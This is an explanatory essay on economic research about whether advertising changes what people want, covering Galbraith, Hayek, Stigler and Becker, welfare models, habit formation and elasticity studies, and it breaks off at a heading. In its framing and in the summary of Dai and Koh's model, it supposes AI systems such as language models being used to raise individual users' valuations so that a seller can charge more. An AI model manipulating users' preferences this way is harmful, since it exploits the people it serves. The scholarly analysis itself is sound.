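# What advertising research says about AI's power to change what people want

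## What does it mean to say that advertising creates wants?

Advertising puts messages before the public to inform people or to influence what they buy, do or favor. This is roughly the Harvard professor Neil Borden's 1942 definition, quoted in MediaPost's *Advertising As Philosophy*. Sellers in the United States spent about $144 billion on advertising in 2011, or around 1% of national output, according to Conversable Economist's *The case for and against advertising* (2012). For about a century, economists and marketers have disagreed over its effect. Some hold that advertising makes people want more things, or different things, than they otherwise would. Others hold that it mostly moves buyers from one brand to another without changing what they want.

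This disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence. AI systems can hold a conversation, adapt to one person and learn from results, and one worry is that they could reshape what their users want. A century of advertising is a reason for calm only if it barely changed what people want, and only if AI resembles advertising in whatever respect kept the effect small. Checking either condition requires first settling what "changing what people want" means, and writers on advertising have used the phrase for several different things.

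### What an advertisement can change

Suppose a smoker sees a poster for Lucky Strike cigarettes and then buys a pack. The poster may have drawn the smoker's attention to a brand they already liked by bringing it to mind near a shop. It may have changed a belief, if the smoker came away thinking, rightly or wrongly, that Lucky Strike is milder than other brands. Or the campaign may have changed the situation in which the smoker chooses. Once everyone has seen the posters, other people attach a meaning to the pack that they didn't before, so the smoker gets something new for the money even though the tobacco is the same.

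A want, or preference, is a person's ranking of options, as distinct from what the person believes, notices or can afford. Advertising changes the want itself only when it changes that ranking. A smoker's want has changed, for example, if they now rank a Lucky Strike, or smoking in general, above things that used to come first, even though what they notice, believe and can obtain is the same as before.

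Sales figures cannot separate these cases, because each of them sells a pack. A better test is what would stop the person buying. An effect on attention fades when the reminders stop, accurate information undoes an effect on belief, and the social meaning of the pack disappears if nobody else has seen the campaign. A changed want would survive all three changes. One of these four effects can also lead to another. A teenager who starts smoking because of a false belief may develop a craving that outlasts the belief, in which case the advertisement changed only the belief and nicotine caused the craving.

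Marketing research does not justify inferring one kind of advertising effect from another. Vakratsas and Ambler's *How Advertising Works* reviewed more than 250 articles and books and divided the effects into intermediate ones, such as those on beliefs and attitudes, and behavioral ones, such as brand choice. It found little support for the old idea that these effects occur in a fixed order.

Some writers don't draw this distinction. In *Does Advertising Create Preferences?*, a student paper that draws on the Austrian school of economics, Bowser (2021) argues that preferences are revealed only in action, and so defines "creating" a preference as controlling what someone does. This definition makes the question easier by changing it. A reminder that reliably sold a product would count as creating a want, while a longing that a person never acted on would not count as a want.

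### Four levels of effect

Effects also differ in how broad they are and how long they last. Brand demand is how much people buy of one seller's product, here packs of Lucky Strike. Category demand is how much they buy of that type of product from all sellers, here cigarettes of any brand. Total consumption is all household spending on goods and services, as opposed to saving or leisure. Durable taste concerns whether people keep choosing differently after the influence stops.

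An effect at one of these levels does not imply an effect at the next. Suppose two cigarette brands in a town each sell 100 packs a day, and each starts a campaign that takes sales of ten packs a day from the other. Both still sell 100. Both campaigns work, because either brand would drop to 90 if it alone stopped advertising, but the town smokes as much as before. If the campaigns also bring in new smokers who together buy 20 packs a day, category demand rises by a tenth. Total consumption still doesn't change if the new smokers pay for their cigarettes by drinking less beer. If they save less instead, total consumption rises, but it may fall back within a month of the campaigns ending.

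A finding that advertising has no effect on total consumption is just as hard to apply to individual wants. Someone who permanently switches from beer to cigarettes has changed what they want, with no effect on total consumption. Consumption within a category can also stay flat while people's wants change. If a campaign leads some people to start smoking and disgusts as many others into quitting, the total stays the same.

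The usual yardstick is advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a one percent change in advertising:

elasticity = (% change in sales) ÷ (% change in advertising)

With an elasticity of 0.1, ten percent more advertising brings about one percent more sales. One market can have quite different elasticities at different levels. Say that each of two equal brands gains 0.1% in sales for every extra 1% of its own advertising and loses 0.08% for every extra 1% of its rival's. When both advertise 1% more, each gains only 0.02%, and so does the category. (The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

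The idea behind the measure appears in *Selling Costs* (1943), by the Committee on Price Determination, which worked for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The committee defined selling costs as spending to obtain sales that the firm would not otherwise have made, and treated them, like price, as something a firm can vary to change its sales volume. It noted that situations that are alike except for the amount of selling effort are hard to find. It also noted that cutting selling effort may not undo its effects, since a firm that launches a national campaign and then abandons it is unlikely to return exactly to where it began. An elasticity therefore describes the effect of small changes around present spending, and is a poor guide to what people would want in a world without advertising.

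According to the committee's chapter, a profit-seeking firm raises its selling budget until the last dollar brings in just enough revenue to cover itself and the cost of making the extra goods. This rule applies wherever the extra buyers come from, since the firm earns the same from a pack sold to a rival's customer as from one sold to a new smoker. Large advertising budgets are thus evidence that firms expect advertising to affect demand for their brands, but not evidence of any broader effect, such as creating new smokers.

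### From Marshall to Borden

Economists were late to study advertising. Bagwell (2003), in the survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, attributes this partly to theory, because the textbook consumer has fixed preferences and knows all prices and qualities, and so has no reason to respond to an advertisement. Timing also played a part, since large-scale brand advertising developed only with the railroads, the telegraph and mass production.

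In *Industry and Trade* (1919), the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall drew the first lasting distinction, between constructive and combative advertising. Constructive advertising helps people satisfy wants they already have, for instance by telling them that a product exists and where to find it. Combative advertising takes buyers from rivals, largely by repeating a name, and much of it is wasted because competitors' campaigns cancel each other out. In the passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Marshall attributed the power of repetition to "the blind force of habit", since people tend to prefer what is familiar. But Marshall thought that no amount of spending would give a product a permanent hold on people who can test it for themselves, unless it is fairly good for its price. He made an exception for medicines that claim to treat subtle diseases, because buyers cannot easily tell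 whether they work. This limit on advertising is weakest where buyers get poor feedback from experience.

In 1933, Edward Chamberlin of Harvard built advertising into the theory of the firm. He defined selling costs as those a firm incurs to alter its demand curve, the relation between the price it charges and the quantity it sells. *E H Chamberlin*, a paper from the University of Glasgow, recounts that he acknowledged Marshall's distinction as one of his starting points. He also remarked that "a monopoly of Lucky Strikes does not constitute a monopoly of cigarettes", and drew separate demand curves for a seller who cuts prices alone and for one whose competitors all follow.

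Chamberlin gave two reasons why people respond to advertising: it informs them, and it alters their wants. Bagwell points out that these should have opposite effects on price sensitivity. News about prices makes buyers more sensitive to price, while a created attachment to a brand makes them less so. Murray Rothbard objected to the second reason in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, calling the idea that selling costs "create" demand a determinist fallacy. His objection applies to the claim that advertisements dictate choices, but Chamberlin needed only the weaker claim that they alter wants.

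In *The Economic Effects of Advertising* (1942), Borden gave the first two levels their classic names, calling brand demand "selective demand" and category demand "primary demand." His case studies suggested that advertising works mainly on selective demand. Time reported that the book's overall verdict was favorable to advertising. Anna Erickson, the widow of a founder of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, funded the research. Readers may want to discount the verdict for that reason, but the distinction is still useful.

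Later economists held three views of why people respond to advertising. The persuasive view, dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, is that advertising changes tastes and makes buyers loyal to brands. The informative view, which Chicago economists such as George Stigler and Lester Telser developed in the 1960s, is that advertising makes it easier to find out what is for sale, and that even an advertisement without facts can be a sign that the seller offers good value. The complementary view, which Stigler and Gary Becker set out in 1977, is that tastes stay fixed and people consume the advertising along with the product. Reason's *Advertising's Heisenberg Problem* gives the example of the Nike swoosh on a shoe, which lets the wearer signal an association with a certain image.

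These views correspond fairly closely to changes in what people want, what they believe and the situation in which they choose. None of the views focuses on attention, although the economist Phillip Nelson, a proponent of the informative view, acknowledged that advertisements remind people of products they have already tried. Bagwell concludes from the evidence that no single view holds in all settings.

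### Galbraith's dependence effect

The best-known claim that advertising creates wants comes from the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*. His target was the assumption that a rich society gains by producing ever more. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If the case for more production is that it satisfies urgent wants, those wants must arise independently of production.
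2. As a society grows richer, production itself gives rise to more and more of its wants, passively as people emulate their neighbors and actively through advertising and salesmanship.
3. Satisfying wants of that kind cannot justify the production that gave rise to them.
4. So nobody can assume that welfare is greater at a higher level of production than at a lower one. It may be the same.

Galbraith objected to how some wants arise, not to their frivolity. If demons assailed a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, he wrote, there would be every reason to applaud the effort to supply them. That effort is harder to defend if the man has cultivated the demons himself and each attempt to satisfy them stirs them up further. According to Bowser's summary, Galbraith concluded from this that affluent societies overspend on private goods and underfund public services.

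The second step is the argument's main factual claim, and Galbraith's support for it is weak. He pointed to the size of advertising budgets and to the campaigns that new products need, but competition between brands would produce both. He also argued that a hungry man doesn't need to be told about food, so wants that require advertising cannot be very urgent. This confuses wanting something with noticing it or knowing about it. A sick man may urgently want a remedy but need an advertisement to learn that one exists. However, the second step also relies on emulation. If wants are created mainly by emulation, much of the argument would still hold even if advertisements were found to have little effect.

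### Hayek and Solow reply

Friedrich Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), accepted that people learn most of their wants from others. He thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that learned wants matter less. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, he argued, but that doesn't make a taste for Jane Austen less important. If Galbraith's reasoning were sound, it would count against all literature and art.

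Hayek also argued that producers influence wants but that no producer can "determine" them, because each competes with all the others and with the example of friends and neighbors. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. His confidence therefore depended on many uncoordinated influences acting on each person, as they did in the markets of his day. He believed that the example of others would soon set right even a consumer under pressure from a single producer, but he offered no evidence. Bowser reports a different view from Francis Munier and Zhao Wang, who argued in 2005 that producers decide which options exist and consumers choose among them.

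The literature example rebuts the claim that learned wants are unimportant. It is a weaker reply to the image of the man and his demons, which raises the question of whether people are better off once they have both the new want and the thing that satisfies it. Most readers will say that people are better off for wanting and having Jane Austen's novels, but may hesitate to say the same of cigarettes.

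Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, disputed Galbraith's factual claims instead. He reviewed Galbraith's later book *The New Industrial State* in the magazine *The Public Interest* in 1967 and continued the argument in *The truth further refined* (1968). Limited Inc's *the sovereign and the sovereign consumer* (2012), a blog essay hostile to Solow, quotes the main passages. Solow argued that much advertising only cancels other advertising; otherwise the cigarette and detergent industries could keep expanding until their customers could borrow no more. He thought it must be harder to shift spending between cigarettes and beer than between brands, and much harder still to shift it among food, clothing, cars and housing.

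This armchair argument shows that advertising has limits, which diminishing returns alone would explain, but not that its effect on category demand is near zero. Limited Inc objects that cigarette smoking spread for decades and that household debt later grew enormously while lenders advertised it. Those trends fit Galbraith's view, but they do not show how much of the growth advertising caused. Galbraith replied that Solow was defending a framework in which wants originate with the individual. That may explain Solow's motives, but it is not evidence about advertising.

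Critics of Galbraith have often relied on evidence about demand for particular brands, when they needed evidence about demand for whole types of product. David Henderson's Econlib entry on him notes that General Motors, one of Galbraith's favorite examples of a firm beyond the reach of the market, had lost more than half of its roughly 50 percent share of US car sales by 2005. Bowser cites New Coke, which Coca-Cola launched in April 1985 with heavy advertising and reversed 77 days later. Both cases count strongly against the idea that a big company can make people buy whatever it likes, but they don't rule out that car advertising made Americans keener on cars.

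### What evidence can settle

Grabowski (1976), in *The Effects of Advertising on the Interindustry Distribution of Demand*, judged the issues between Galbraith and Solow to be "ultimately empirical". He was right about their dispute, because whether advertising moves money from beer to cigarettes, or from saving to spending, is a question of fact, even if the early statistical tests he reviewed gave conflicting answers. Hayek's claim that no single producer can determine what people want is also empirical, as is the question of how long any change lasts.

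Whether a want counts for less because a seller helped produce it is a question of value, and so is the choice of which preferences to use in judging the result. The economist Dorothea Braithwaite, whose 1928 paper Bagwell describes, measured buyers' gains by their demand before the advertising. By that measure, she found that a monopolist's advertising can benefit buyers only if the price also falls. Advocates of the complementary view use demand that includes the effect of the advertising. A smoker who pays more for Lucky Strike after a campaign is worse off by Braithwaite's measure but may be better off by theirs. Sales data cannot show which measure is right, and anyone judging an AI system that had changed what its users want would face the same choice.

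## How does economic theory describe a want that can change?

For a long time economic theory had no description of changing wants. Benhabib, Bisin and Jackson, in *Social Economics*, trace the tradition of taking preferences as given to Milton Friedman's 1953 work and add that economists are also reluctant to assume that people's preferences differ. Gary Becker remarks in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* that in earlier work on advertising, "consumer preferences were thought to be either too stable or too easily manipulated." Since the 1970s, economists have built three formal models of a buyer who responds to advertising. The models can predict identical behavior but differ in how they explain it and in whether they imply that the buyer is better off.

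### Three models of one purchase

A utility function is a formula that gives each combination of goods a number, with higher numbers for the combinations a person ranks higher. Suppose a coffee drinker has this one:

utility = a·ln(x) + y

Here x is cups of coffee a week, y is the money left for everything else, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each further cup worth less than the one before. The number a measures how keen the person is on coffee. An extra cup is worth about a/x dollars, and the drinker keeps buying until that equals the price p, which happens at a/p cups. If a is 10 and coffee is a dollar a cup, the drinker buys ten cups a week. If an advertising campaign then raises a to 12, the drinker buys twelve.

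*Advertising And Welfare*, a 1978 model by Dixit and Norman, puts the persuasive view in mathematical form. The number *a* represents a taste, and the campaign has changed it. The drinker used to prefer two dollars to an eleventh and twelfth cup, and now prefers the cups.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, keep tastes fixed. In their theory, what people ultimately want are things like social prestige or the enjoyment of music, which they produce at home from the goods they buy and their own time, skill and knowledge. Advertising is another input. In the simplest version, Z = g(A)·x, where Z is the amount of prestige, x the amount of the product and g(A) the prestige that each unit yields when the firm advertises at level A. If the product's price is p, a unit of prestige costs the buyer p/g(A), which Stigler and Becker call its shadow price. More advertising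 lowers the shadow price, and people respond as they would to any other price cut. The extra prestige need not be real, as long as the household believes in it, "correctly or incorrectly".

In this simple version, if each cup yields more prestige, the drinker could get as much as before from fewer cups. Sales rise only if demand for prestige grows by a larger percentage than its yield per cup. With a logarithmic utility function, the two effects cancel exactly and the campaign doesn't change sales. The coffee example requires Stigler and Becker's more general version, in which advertising and coffee can combine in any way. Setting Z = a(A)·ln(x), with utility equal to Z + y, reproduces the example.

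*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) presents the third model, in which people consume advertising in its own right. Utility is U(A, X, Y), where A is advertising, X the advertised product and Y everything else. The key assumption is that U_AX is positive, which means that an extra unit of the product is worth more to someone who has seen more advertising for it, much as an extra cup of coffee is worth more to someone who has sugar to put in it. The advertising itself may be pleasant or unpleasant. If it is unpleasant, viewers need some compensation for watching, which on this theory is why commercials come with free television programs. Tastes again stay fixed, because U already covers every possible level of advertising.

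All three models can give the same demand, a/p cups, at every price and every level of advertising. So even a complete record of the drinker's coffee purchases would not show whether the campaign changed a want. Economists call this an identification problem. If the records show only a whole market's total purchases, the informative view can fit them too. Suppose ten people each buy 1/p cups, and a campaign tells two more people like them that the café exists. Demand again rises from 10/p to 12/p, although nobody's taste has changed and nobody values the advertisement itself. Records of who bought would identify this last case, but telling the other three apart requires evidence other than purchases, such as what buyers believe about the product or what they would pay to avoid the advertisements.

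Stigler and Becker's claim that advertising leaves tastes alone is therefore an assumption rather than a finding. They say that their thesis cannot be directly proved, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. They argue that explaining behavior by a change in tastes ends an inquiry, whereas looking for hidden changes in prices and incomes continues it. That is a fair warning against explaining every surprise by a new taste. But their own method is open to the same complaint, because nobody can observe how a household turns coffee into prestige, and a determined theorist can nearly always find some shadow price that might have moved. Bagwell similarly criticizes the complementary view because its predictions often depend on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

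### Which taste should judge the change?

The models disagree about whether the drinker has gained. Judged by the old taste, the drinker loses about 18 cents by moving from ten cups to twelve, because ten cups are worth 10·ln(10) − 10, or about $13.03, after paying for them, and twelve are worth 10·ln(12) − 12, or about $12.85. Judged by the new taste, which puts 12 in place of 10 before the logarithm, the drinker gains about 19 cents from the same move. On Becker and Murphy's reading, the right comparison is between ten cups without the campaign and twelve cups with it, and the drinker gains about $4.79. The second column of figures assumes the seller also raises the price by five percent, so that the drinker buys 11.4 cups.

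| How the change is judged | Price stays at $1.00 | Price rises to $1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| By the old taste | −$0.18 | −$0.66 |
| By the new taste | +$0.19 | −$0.40 |
| With the advertisement as a good | +$4.79 | +$4.21 |

Stigler and Becker's model can produce either the first row or the third. If the campaign's claim that each cup now yields more is true, the drinker gains $4.79. If the claim is false but the drinker believes it, each extra cup yields only what it would have before, and the drinker loses 18 cents.

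Of the $4.79, the campaign adds $4.61 to the value of the ten cups the drinker was already buying, and the two extra cups add the other 19 cents (figures are rounded). The sales data don't support the $4.61. It depends on the formula's unstated convention that advertising makes no difference to someone who drinks exactly one cup. With ln(x/20) in place of ln(x), the drinker still buys ten cups before the campaign and twelve after it, but loses about $1.20, because the campaign now makes anyone who drinks fewer than 20 cups a week feel deprived.

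The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, points out that advertisements that make people discontented with what they own increase demand as effectively as those that make a shoe more glamorous. He adds that Becker and Murphy's theory comes with a test, since people pay for what is good and must be paid or forced to put up with what is bad, and he concludes that most advertising is a bad. The test is useful but imprecise. Someone may want to skip a commercial because it is dull and takes time, and we learn little from that about whether the commercial makes their coffee more enjoyable.

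Choosing between the old taste and the new one is no easier, because neither standard can distinguish harmful influence from education. When a campaign changes a person's taste but not prices or income, the new basket is never better by the old taste, because the person could have bought it before and chose otherwise. By the same reasoning, going back is never better by the new taste. If we judged only by the old taste, we would therefore count every change in wants as a loss, even a child's learning to love music, while if we judged only by the new taste, we would approve of every change, even the work of Galbraith's demons.

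Dixit and Norman avoided the choice by showing that it sometimes doesn't matter. They considered a small increase in advertising that lets a monopolist charge more. In Bagwell's notation, the effect on welfare, counting both buyers and the seller, is roughly

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − D·ΔP

where ΔΠ is the change in profit, D the quantity sold before and ΔP the rise in price. The last term is the extra money that existing customers pay. The seller counts it as a gain, but for society it only moves money from one pocket to another. A monopolist advertises up to the point where a little more would add nothing to profit. At that point ΔΠ is zero and ΔW is negative, so slightly less advertising would be better for society. The choice of taste drops out because it matters very little for small changes. If the campaign had raised a to 11 instead of 12, the loss of 18 cents and the gain of 19 would both have shrunk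 to about 5.

This result holds only if advertising raises the price, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence on that. It also leaves out any benefit to existing customers, such as the $4.61. Bagwell shows that if one counts such benefits, a monopolist may advertise too little, even when advertising raises the price. Shapiro (1980), commenting on the original article in *Advertising and Welfare*, objects that the argument fails with more than one consumer. Suppose two people drink five cups of coffee each, and a campaign makes only one of them like coffee more. Judged by the new tastes, that person should have had more of the ten cups from the start. Advertising that shifts cups to that person brings a gain that Dixit and Norman's calculation omits.

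In theory, the choice of taste matters less again when advertisers can target individuals. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) model a seller who can, at a cost, raise each person's valuation of a product (the most that person would pay) by a chosen amount. They have in mind targeted online advertising and conversation with AI systems such as large language models. In their main example, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a monopolist who doesn't advertise charges 0.50. If advertising has to raise everyone's valuation equally, the price rises to about 0.57. If the increase can differ from person to person, the most profitable price is about 0.82, because the seller raises the valuations of people just below that price just enough that they will pay it.

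Those people now pay more than the product was worth to them under their old tastes, and they gain nothing under their new ones because the price equals the product's full value to them. People who would have bought anyway pay 0.82 instead of 0.50. Buyers' total gain falls from 0.125 to about 0.016, even when measured by the new tastes. The harm comes from the seller's aims rather than from precision itself. In the same model, a planner with the same tools who wanted to help consumers could lower the price to about 0.27. The model assumes this degree of control over valuations, without evidence that any real system has it.

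Jess Benhabib and Alberto Bisin proposed in 2010 that a change should count as an improvement only if it is one by both sets of tastes. In Molinari and Turino's formal version, in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, a household is better off with advertising only if it ranks its outcome with advertising at least as high as its outcome without, both by the tastes it has with advertising and by those it would have had otherwise, and strictly higher by one of them. The same rule can identify harm. At $1.05 a cup, the coffee drinker is worse off by both sets of tastes, and a price rise of about 1.6% would have been enough to make that true.

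If the price stays the same, the test is inconclusive, as it is whenever only tastes change. It would also be inconclusive for an AI system that changed what its users want but not their options or prices. The test can show that an influence is harmful because of what comes with it, such as higher prices or longer working hours, but it can't show whether a new want is bad in itself.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel reached a similar position in 2009 by defining welfare in terms of choice instead of well-being. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Someone who chooses ten cups of coffee before a campaign and twelve after it has made conflicting choices, so neither option counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel allow choices that rest on a misunderstanding to be set aside. This helps when a campaign deceives people,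 but not when it leaves them well informed and wanting more coffee.

### Habits and addictions

So far the new taste has simply appeared. Models of habit formation, which Robert Pollak and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed around 1970, make today's taste depend on what the person consumed before. Let the coffee drinker's keenness each week be

a = 5 + 0.5 × (cups drunk last week)

At a dollar a cup, a drinker who had ten cups last week will have ten again this week, because 5 plus half of ten is ten. If a campaign adds 2 to a for a single week, the drinker has twelve cups that week, then eleven, then ten and a half. The excess halves each week and soon disappears. If the campaign keeps adding 2 every week, consumption climbs toward fourteen cups a week. The lasting increase is four cups, twice what the campaign adds each week, because habit reinforces the effect.

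Habit also makes people respond more to prices in the long run. If the price falls to 90 cents and stays there, the drinker buys 11.1 cups in the first week but eventually buys 12.5 a week. A week-long experiment may therefore understate the effect of a permanent change.

Advertising can have a fading effect on sales even without habit. Many studies of advertising assume a stock of goodwill, the remaining effect of past advertisements on demand, which shrinks by a fixed fraction each period. Bagwell shows that this assumption can lead to an equation in which current sales depend on current advertising and last period's sales, as in the habit model. He notes that this approach attributes all persistence in sales to advertising. A researcher who estimates the equation cannot tell from the fit alone whether people remember the campaign or have acquired a habit. A temporary price cut could distinguish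 the two explanations. If people form habits, sales would stay higher after the cut ended, because drinking extra coffee builds the habit whatever the reason for drinking it. The cut would not add to goodwill.

Stigler and Becker also explain habits without assuming that tastes change. People who listen to a lot of good music build up "consumption capital", a store of skill that lets them get more enjoyment from each hour, so they listen more. Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction. Harmful addiction works in reverse, as with heroin, where past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. If people will give up a lot to keep their euphoria near its old level, they take more and more heroin while getting less and less out of it.

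Becker and Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction extends this account to consumers who consider the future. They know that smoking today will increase their craving tomorrow, and they smoke only if it seems worthwhile with its later effects included. This foresight is the main difference from simple habit models, in which people form habits without considering where they lead. The difference is testable, because a smoker who looks ahead should cut down as soon as the government announces a future cigarette tax, while one who only follows habit should wait until the tax takes effect.

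The two theories differ greatly on when an influence is harmful. Stigler and Becker argue that people who take heroin with an accurate idea of the consequences are better off than if someone prevented them. If people look ahead in this way, an advertisement can trap them only by misleading them. But if they don't, even an honest advertisement can start a habit they would have refused had they foreseen it.

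### How a brief push can last

In the simple habit model, every temporary push fades. That changes if the habit has an S-shaped response, weak at low and high levels of consumption and strong in between. Suppose the coffee drinker's keenness follows the old rule up to twelve cups, but then rises more steeply for a while, perhaps because coffee has become part of the working day:

- After a week of 12 cups or fewer, a = 5 + 0.5 × last week's cups.
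- After a week of 12 to 15 cups, a = 2 × last week's cups − 13.
- After a week of 15 cups or more, a = 9.5 + 0.5 × last week's cups.

Consumption still holds steady at ten cups a week, but it now also holds steady at nineteen. Thirteen is a tipping point, and consumption moves away from it in either direction. A one-week push of 2 takes the drinker from ten cups to twelve, and consumption then falls to eleven and ten and a half, as before. A one-week push of 4 takes it to fourteen, after which it rises to fifteen, seventeen, eighteen and eventually nineteen. This second push has a permanent effect unless a later one brings consumption below thirteen.

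The numbers are invented, and perhaps few real habits work like this. But the possibility that some do limits what researchers can infer from weak influences. Someone who tested a hundred small campaigns on this drinker would find that every effect faded within weeks. If they concluded that the effects of advertising always fade, they would be right about pushes of 2 but badly wrong about a push of 4. So evidence that ordinary advertising wears off is most reliable as a guide to influences of similar strength.

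Each resting point also seems right to the person who has reached it. Judged by their current tastes, someone used to ten cups would lose about $2.58 a week by moving to nineteen, and someone used to nineteen would lose about $3.20 a week by moving back to ten. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, warn against assuming that a society does well because it supplies what people want. When wants adjust to what is on offer, a match between the two may show only that the society is stable. They accept that the match would mean more if wants developed in the way that gave people the most satisfaction.

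### Markets, institutions and chosen preferences

Advertising is only one of the things that could shape wants. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other institutions "influence the evolution of values, tastes and personalities" (as quoted by the legal scholar Claire Hill). Preferences are endogenous when the economic and social processes they affect also shape them. A market can shape preferences without any seller intending it, for example by rewarding some traits or changing how parents raise their children.

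Bowles drew his evidence from several fields. In one experiment, people who proposed how to split a sum of money offered less when the experimenters described the task as a deal between a seller and a buyer. The sociologist Melvin Kohn found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work valued self-direction more outside work, including in their children. A 1959 comparison of traditional societies found that herding and farming societies trained children to be obedient, while hunting and fishing societies encouraged self-reliance.

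These findings make it plausible that economic life shapes what people value, but none of them proves it. People in the experiment may have had the same preferences throughout and seen a sale as an occasion for bargaining. People who already value independence may look for independent jobs. Farming societies differ from hunting societies in many other ways.

Many economists are also wary of the approach, since a theory that can assume any preference can explain any behavior. *Social Norms and Preferences* (Postlewaite, 2010) describes economists' reluctance to include social influences in their models, and surveys work that derives a concern for status from ordinary preferences. Someone may want a high rank for the goods and opportunities it brings, in which case their apparent taste for status would vanish if rank stopped bringing them.

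Hoff and Stiglitz (2016), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, go further than Bowles. They contrast the rational actor of standard economics and the "quasi-rational" actor of early behavioral economics, who is swayed by the moment of decision, with an "enculturated actor" whose preferences, perception and thinking are shaped by society. It is already hard to tell from sales data whether a want, a belief or attention has changed. If they are right, it is harder still, because the same social experience can change all three together.

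In most of these theories, something outside the person shapes their preferences. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Bernheim and three co-authors, instead models people as helping to form their own. A person adopts a worldview, which determines how they judge their experiences, and can change it over time. When considering the future, they give some weight to their present worldview and some to the one they expect to hold by then. The balance between these weights is called mindset flexibility. Someone who is indifferent to coffee but expects to come to love it will count that future enjoyment as a reason to start drinking it if they are flexible, but will judge it by their present indifference if they are not. The conflict between old and new tastes therefore arises within the person deciding, and different people may resolve it differently.

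## How much does advertising sell for the brand that pays for it?

Purchase records can show how large an effect the three models of a buyer have to explain, though not which model is right. Most of this evidence concerns brand demand. Since the 1980s, researchers' average estimate of advertising's effect on a brand's sales has fallen by about 90%, mainly because their methods have improved.

### The older estimates

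The older estimates came mostly from regressions, which compare a brand's sales at times or places with more and less advertising. In 1984 Gert Assmus and two colleagues averaged the published results and found a short-term elasticity of 0.22. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) repeated the exercise with 872 estimates from 57 studies and found an average of 0.12. Of those estimates, 53% were significantly above zero, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Elasticities were higher for durable goods and for products early in their life, and higher for television than for print.

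If the elasticity stays constant, doubling a brand's advertising multiplies its sales by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. A brand with sales of $100 million a year would gain about $8.7 million if the elasticity is 0.12 and about $0.7 million if it is 0.01.

Regressions tend to overstate the effect because firms advertise when and where they expect to sell. A toy maker that advertises in December will see its advertising and its sales rise together, even if nobody watches the commercials. Economists call this reverse causation, since expected sales cause the advertising.

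The bias can be far larger than the effect an advertisement needs to pay for itself. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives an example in which showing someone an online advertisement costs half a cent and a sale earns $30, so the advertiser breaks even if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. If the firm aims the advertisement at people who were already one percentage point more likely to buy, anyone who simply compares viewers with non-viewers will credit the advertisement with a difference 60 times the break-even effect. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a large data company, who called this comparison "straightforward" in 2008 and used it to report a 300% improvement. They point out that if such figures were right, advertising should have cost at least ten times as much as it did.

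### Trials on cable television

A trial removes this bias by randomly choosing who sees the advertisements. In the 1980s the research company Information Resources Inc. ran trials that used "split cable" to send different commercials to households in the same town, then compared what they bought. In 1995 Leonard Lodish of the Wharton School and six colleagues published a combined analysis of 389 such trials. For established products the average elasticity was 0.05, less than half of Sethuraman and colleagues' figure.

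Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the television advertisements raised sales by 18% on average when they worked. This average leaves out the trials in which the advertisements did not work, so the average across all trials could still be low. The 18% figure is probably also too high even for the advertisements that worked, because each trial had at most about 3,000 households. In a trial that small, an effect has to look large to stand out from chance, so the trials that count as successes are disproportionately those in which chance exaggerated the result.

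Later split-cable trials, completed up to 2003, suggested that television advertising for established products had become more effective since the mid-1990s, according to *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests* by Hu, Hayati and colleagues.

### 288 brands

In the broadest study, *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) matched television advertising to weekly sales in 12,671 American stores from 2010 to 2014. They could match 288 of the 500 best-selling brands of packaged consumer goods to advertising records. They used the same method for every brand so that they could not report only the interesting results.

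Shapiro and colleagues did not run a trial, so they needed variation in advertising that was unrelated to expected sales. They found it in how American television airtime is sold. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, and purchases of the rest depend on which slots happen to be free or cheap in each city. A brand may therefore run more commercials in Denver than in Phoenix in a given week without expecting to sell more there. The researchers controlled for seasons, national trends and lasting differences between stores, and treated the remaining variation as close to random.

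Without such corrections, the median elasticity was 0.030. Allowing for differences between stores lowered it to 0.022, allowing for seasons lowered it to 0.015, and the full method gave 0.014. The mean was 0.023. These figures include effects on sales over the following year, so they contrast even more sharply with the older short-term averages.

Four fifths of the estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.09. Two thirds were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 26% were significantly positive and 7% significantly negative. Much of this spread is probably noise, because the most precise estimates were closest to the average.

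The method would fail if firms could predict brief local surges in demand and advertise more during them. As a check, Shapiro and colleagues compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising. They found almost the same median effect. Their results cover established brands and may not apply to new products.

For most of these brands, the last dollar of advertising lost money. A brand with the median revenue in the data ($341 million a year) and the median television budget ($10.5 million) would spend $105,000 to advertise 1% more. At an elasticity of 0.014, that would bring in about $48,000 in sales. If the manufacturer keeps 30% of that as gross profit, it earns about $14,000 and loses 86 cents of each extra dollar. At the older elasticity of 0.12, the same $105,000 would have earned about $123,000, so budgets of this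 size make sense only if the older estimates are right.

Shapiro and colleagues did a similar calculation, in which they estimated how much each brand would have gained or lost by skipping one week's advertising. At a 30% margin, 88% of brands would have saved money, and the median loss on that week's spending was 88%. The share that would have saved money was 92% at a 20% margin and 83% at a 40% margin.

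### Publication bias

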